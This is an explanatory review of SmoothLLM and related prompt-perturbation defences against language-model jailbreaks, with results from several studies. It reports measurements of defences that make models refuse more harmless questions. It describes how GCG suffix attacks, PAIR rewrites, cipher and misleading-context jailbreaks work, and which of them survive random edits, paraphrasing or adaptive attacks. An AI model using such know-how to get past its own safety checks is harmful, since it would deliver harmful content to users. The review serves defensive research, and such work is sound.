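*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combines random character edits with a majority vote like the one in randomised smoothing. It aims to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse to.

Perturbing a prompt has a slightly different aim from perturbing an image, because there is no true label to restore. A jailbreak typically combines a harmful request with something that keeps the model from refusing it. The defence only has to disable the second part, because the model should then refuse the request. It therefore depends on the model's existing safety training.

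### Editing copies and counting jailbreaks

SmoothLLM has two main settings, the number of copies N and the edit rate q, which is the share of characters it changes in each copy. It works in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly edit a share q of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have a judge, such as a second language model or a check for certain phrases, decide whether each answer is a jailbreak.
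4. If more than half the answers are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the harmless answers.

The vote needs the judge because a language model returns free text, whereas an image classifier returns labels that a program can count. An operator could also have the system refuse when most answers are jailbreaks, since the judge has already flagged them.

Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of edit. An insertion adds a random character after each selected one, a swap replaces each selected character with a random one, and a patch replaces a run of consecutive characters. At q = 10%, each copy of a 200-character prompt gets 20 edits. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defence has no information about whether there is an attack or where it might be.

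### The fragility of optimised suffixes

The main tests used GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string of characters to add to the end of a harmful request. The string usually looks like nonsense. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2, two open-weight chat models from 2023.

Robey and colleagues then edited only the suffixes. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters by insertion or in a patch cut attack success to below 1%. (The caption of their chart gives this result for swaps, but Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) repeats it for insertions and patches.) The full defence, using swaps and more than six copies, also cut attack success to below 1% on both models.

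A single edited copy probably defends less well than the first of these results suggests. With two copies and q = 10%, the attack still succeeded on Vicuna 19.1% of the time against insertions, 13.9% against swaps and 39.8% against patches. SmoothLLM counts a tie as safe, so these attacks succeeded only when both copies produced a jailbreak, and one copy alone must do so at least as often. A patch can fall anywhere in the prompt and miss the suffix, but insertions and swaps still change about a tenth of it.

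The judge may account for part of the gap. At high edit rates, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges count such replies as jailbreaks. When Robey and colleagues used only a few copies, 20% edits sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than lighter edits. Prompts therefore also have a recovery window, in which the edits break the suffix but leave the request readable.

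### Changed characters and changed tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Changing one character can turn one token into several different ones and move the boundaries of its neighbours. GCG chooses its suffix token by token, so a single edit can replace an optimised token with tokens that the search never tried.

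This explanation for the fragility is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *SMOOTHLLM* documents the fragility without testing its cause. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper describing a toolbox for testing language models, points out that attacks like GCG can find token sequences that no typed text would produce. When the attacker submits the suffix as text, the tokeniser may merge characters across the boundary between the request and the suffix, so the model receives different tokens from those the attack found. Correcting this and other tokenisation errors raised measured attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, data and attack algorithms. Small changes in tokens can evidently spoil an attack even when the visible text stays almost the same. But the corrections also covered stray spaces and the markers that end a turn, so the merged tokens may account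 for only part of the gain.

A direct test would change the same number of characters in two ways that alter different numbers of tokens. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, came close to this by measuring how GCG's success on Llama 2 fell as they changed more characters of the suffix. They fitted a curve to each kind of edit:

success after i changes ≈ a · e^(−bi) + c

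The table gives values calculated from their fitted curves.

| Characters changed | Attack success, swaps | Attack success, patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 19% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |

Each extra swap removes about 31% of the attack's remaining success above the floor c, while each extra character in a patch removes only about 11%. The token explanation predicts a difference like this, because ten scattered swaps can alter ten tokens, while ten neighbouring characters may belong to only three or four.

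Kumarappan and Mehrotra instead suggest that a suffix depends on a small set of critical characters, which a patch can miss. If each edit hits a critical character with probability p, the attack survives i edits with probability (1 − p)^i, which gives the exponential part of the curve. For swaps, though, p comes out at 0.31, so nearly a third of the characters would have to be critical. Such a large fraction is easier to explain if the critical units are tokens, since changing any character in a critical token would stop the attack.

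Neither explanation has much support beyond the shape of these curves, and the curves are rough. Swaps and patches leave the same prompt when no characters are changed, so the two formulas should give the same success rate, but they give 31% and 21%. The patch curve also conflicts with the 2023 result, since it still gives a success rate of nearly 10% after ten changes to a suffix of about 100 characters.

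### A guarantee that assumes fragility

Robey and colleagues based a guarantee on this fragility. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever k or more of its characters differ from the original, and works whenever fewer do. Let the prompt have m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and let the defence swap M = qm characters in each copy. The number X that fall in the suffix then follows

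P(X = i) = (m_S choose i) · (m − m_S choose M − i) / (m choose M)

(*SMOOTHLLM* prints the first factor as "M choose i", apparently by mistake, because the probabilities would then not add up to 1.)

The guarantee uses α, the chance that one copy defeats the attack. For a k-unstable suffix, α is the chance that at least k edits fall in the suffix, apart from a small correction for swaps that replace a character with itself. The chance that the vote defeats the attack then follows from the voting calculation used for images, except that a tie counts in the defender's favour.

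Unlike a certificate for images, SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only k-unstable suffixes, so an operator would need to know beforehand how fragile the attacks will be.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested that assumption with GCG and a second attack on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success decayed exponentially towards a floor, where k-instability predicts a drop to zero. They therefore proposed a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once the defence has changed at least k of its characters. This gives

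α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(X ≥ k)

In their worked example, an organisation wants to defeat at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2, so it accepts a residual success rate of ε = 5%. The fitted curve for swaps falls below that level at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence makes 24 swaps.

On average, ten of the 24 swaps fall in the suffix, and at least six do so with probability 0.978. One copy therefore defeats the attack with probability of at least 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.93. If the copies fail independently, a majority of three defeats it with probability

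0.929³ + 3 × 0.929² × 0.071 ≈ 0.986

Three copies therefore meet the 95% target. Even two are enough, because SmoothLLM treats a tie as safe. Kumarappan and Mehrotra choose ten copies, far more than their assumptions require.

### Whether the copies fail independently

SmoothLLM edits each copy of a prompt separately, so the calculation is correct if α is the rate for that prompt. But the 5% in the example is an average over many prompts and, as with random defences for images, the rate for a single prompt can differ from the average.

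Suppose first that every suffix has a 5% chance of still working after six or more changes. Three copies then defeat each attack about 98.6% of the time, as calculated above. Now suppose instead that one suffix in twenty works after any number of changes, and that the others always fail after six or more. Three copies then defeat about 94.9% of attacks, and no number of copies can defeat more than 95%, because a resistant suffix works in every copy. The average residual success rate is 5% in both cases, but extra copies can reduce it only in the first.

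The published curves do not distinguish these cases. Average success would decline gradually even if each suffix had a sharp threshold, as long as the thresholds varied, because the average would equal the share of suffixes whose threshold was higher than the number of edits. The 2025 test therefore rules out a single k for all suffixes, but each suffix could still have its own k.

The floor in the curves suggests that a few suffixes survive heavy editing, although errors by the judge could also produce it. Success rates for each suffix would settle the question. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their framework assumes fairly independent effects, which may not hold for attacks that exploit particular linguistic structures.

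### Prompts whose meaning carries the attack

Many jailbreaks are fluent text that presents the harmful request in a misleading context, with no strange suffix. A few misspellings leave both the request and the context clear, so k in the guarantee is larger than the number of edits and α is close to zero.

PAIR, the second attack in the 2025 test, has one language model rewrite a request until the target model complies. SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. On most models, the reduction was much smaller than against GCG. Kumarappan and Mehrotra likewise found that PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's as they changed more characters, and levelled off higher.

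Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested several defences on fluent jailbreaks. Their audit, a preprint from August 2026, used six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources. It contains 13,800 records, of which 2,400 concern the three defences that perturb the prompt:

- SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 10% of the characters swapped.
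- Self-denoised smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens, has the same model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies.
- Semantic smoothing, which takes a vote over seven copies that a language model has reworded, for example by paraphrasing, summarising or translating them.

The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing |
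|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 36% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1, Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% |

On average, SmoothLLM made no detectable difference. This fits an α close to zero, which Pratap and colleagues predicted before inspecting the results. (Their "escape probability" is the same α, the chance that one copy defeats the attack.) But four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so no defence could have improved them, and the evidence about protection comes only from Granite and Phi-4.

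SmoothLLM raised attack success on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the edits disturbed the surface wording on which the model's refusals depend, while leaving the request clear. If so, heavier editing should raise attack success further on models that are close to complying, but they did not test this. A control that votes over ten unedited copies would also help, because the undefended model answered only once and the vote alone could have changed the result.

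The increase may also be due to chance. Its p-value is about 0.03, but the audit covers 30 combinations of model and single-turn defence, without a correction for testing so many. One or two p-values this low could arise even if no defence had any effect. The increases under semantic smoothing are weaker evidence. With 200 runs per model with the defence and 100 without, a standard test gives p-values of about 0.15 for Phi-4 and 0.28 for Granite.

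Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under self-denoised smoothing is much harder to attribute to chance (p < 0.001). Hiding words and then filling in the gaps may sometimes remove enough of the misleading context for the model to refuse. However, 43 of the 600 runs with this defence ended in errors, and the percentages cover only the completed runs.

All the attacks in the audit were non-adaptive. The prompts were also public, so the developers of the four resistant models may have trained them to refuse these or similar prompts. An automated judge labelled the answers, and three people checked only a subset.

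Under semantic smoothing, the seven reworded copies of a prompt tended to be all safe or all jailbroken, whereas many votes would have been split if every prompt had the same α. At least for fluent attacks, the outcome seems to depend mostly on the prompt and the model, so adding copies to the vote would change little.

### Paraphrasing the prompt

Paraphrasing a prompt can change nearly every token while keeping the meaning. This should work well against a nonsense suffix, which has no meaning for the paraphrase to preserve. "Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing" reported good results against GCG, which generates such suffixes, and against PAIR, which writes fluent prompts. But if an attack depends on the prompt's meaning, a faithful paraphrase will preserve the attack.

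Paraphrasing can also weaken refusals when there is no attack. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested self-paraphrase, in which the model rewrites the user's request before answering it, with plainly worded unsafe questions on six open-weight models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Five of the six models answered more of the unsafe questions when they used self-paraphrase. For Llama 3.1, the share answered rose from 7.5% to 31.5%.

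Retokenisation, which splits the same text into different tokens, raised the share on four of the six models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where it rose from 18% to 33%. SmoothLLM lowered the share on all six, by at most four percentage points.

None of these questions contained a jailbreak, so the increases cannot come from attacks that survived the defence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing often preserves harmful intent. This explains why the models did not refuse more often, but it does not explain why they refused less often. Paraphrasing may have removed wording that the model had learned to refuse, which is similar to the explanation proposed for Phi-4.

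### Learned edits

Random edits can land in the middle of words that the model needs to understand the request. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, instead searched for a fixed rule that inserts punctuation before, after or around words at certain relative positions in the prompt. They began with 50 random rules and, over 105 rounds, kept, combined and altered the ones that most reduced the harmfulness of a model's answers to 230 training prompts. The finished rule makes one edited version of each prompt, so the model runs only once per request.

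They applied the same rule to 33 open-weight models and 22 kinds of jailbreak. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 10. For harmful requests, 0 meant no help and 10 meant full compliance. For ordinary questions, the score measured how well the model answered. The table compares the learned rule with RA-LLM, an older defence that drops tokens at random.

| Defence | Average harm score | Harm scores of 8 to 10 | Harm scores of 0 to 2 | Average score on ordinary questions |
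|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 6.1% | 8.62 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 40.2% | 8.28 |
| Learned rule | 4.48 | 26.9% | 50.1% | 8.35 |

The learned rule nearly halved the share of severely harmful answers, while RA-LLM slightly increased it. But more than a quarter of the answers under the learned rule were still severely harmful, and in rare cases a model that had refused the original prompt complied with the edited one.

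The comparison does not show that learning was necessary, because Reš and colleagues did not test SmoothLLM, paraphrasing, or random punctuation with the same budget. They also used the same judge to train and evaluate the rule, so the rule may partly exploit that judge's preferences.

Differences in scoring could also make the same edits look better in one study than in another. Reš and colleagues give a harm score of 0 to any reply that contains no answer, so edits that merely confuse the model count as a good defence. Some of the judges that Robey and colleagues discuss, however, count confused replies as jailbreaks.

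The improvement for each attack type did not depend simply on whether the attack used a fragile suffix or relied on meaning. Some of the largest improvements came against attacks that encode the request in a cipher, where an extra character can corrupt the message, and against some that place the request in a misleading context. For one context-based attack, the median harm score fell from 9 to 3. An attack that optimises its text by random search was among the most resistant, with a median score of 8 after the edits, whereas Robey and colleagues had reduced the success of a random-search attack to nearly zero. The results may differ because the learned rule does not change the characters inside words, but the models and judges were also different.

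Reš and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, but they cite work in which such attacks had success rates mostly above 95% against SmoothLLM. Robey and colleagues' own adaptive test, however, had found no loss of protection.

### The cost to ordinary requests

Edits also make ordinary requests harder for a model to understand. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, SmoothLLM with q = 5% and 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Random guessing gets 50%, so the models lost between a fifth and a quarter of their advantage over chance.

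To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues propose a variant that answers the original, unedited prompt unless every edited copy produces a jailbreak. They report that it matches the undefended model on a test of instruction-following and is about as robust as the standard version. But as described, the variant would answer the original attacked prompt, and so produce a jailbreak, whenever the edits defeated the attack on at least one copy, so the description presumably omits a step.

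Zhang and colleagues measured how much perturbing prompts reduces newer models' performance on GSM8K and IFEval. GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems, and IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as using a required format.

| Model and benchmark | No defence | SmoothLLM | Retokenisation | Self-paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 81% | 55% | 63% | 64% |
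| Llama 3.1, IFEval | 75% | 65% | 39% | 18% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 55% | 44% | 32% | 32% |
| Mistral, IFEval | 51% | 45% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen2, GSM8K | 80% | 72% | 68% | 65% |
| Qwen2, IFEval | 54% | 50% | 41% | 19% |

The losses depend on the kind of edit and the task. SmoothLLM lowered scores most on the word problems, probably because changing a digit changes the problem, while a misspelt word is usually still readable. On multiple-choice questions about law and health, it lowered these three models' scores by at most two points. Self-paraphrase reduced IFEval scores to below 20% for all three, perhaps because a paraphrase easily drops an exact requirement about format or length.

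Reš and colleagues found a small loss, 0.27 points out of 10, but they measured it on short factual questions, which are probably among the easiest requests to understand despite extra punctuation. The result is weak evidence about mathematics or code, where punctuation can change the meaning.

Some perturbations also make models refuse more harmless requests. On safe questions that contain alarming words, SmoothLLM raised the rate of full refusals for all six models that Zhang and colleagues tested, for example from 6.4% to 15.2% on Gemma 2. Retokenisation raised the rate more than SmoothLLM did on five of the models, and on Phi-3.5 the rate rose from 0.8% to 30.1%. Self-paraphrase changed refusals much less.

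SmoothLLM also runs the model N times for every request. Zhang and colleagues measured an increase of more than 400% in response time and energy use on Llama 3.1. Robey and colleagues argue that attackers do most of the computation, because GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find one suffix and the defence needs at most about 20 per prompt. They estimate the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, although with 20 copies it is closer to four. An attacker also runs this search only once for each suffix, while the operator has to process the extra copies for every request, including harmless ones.
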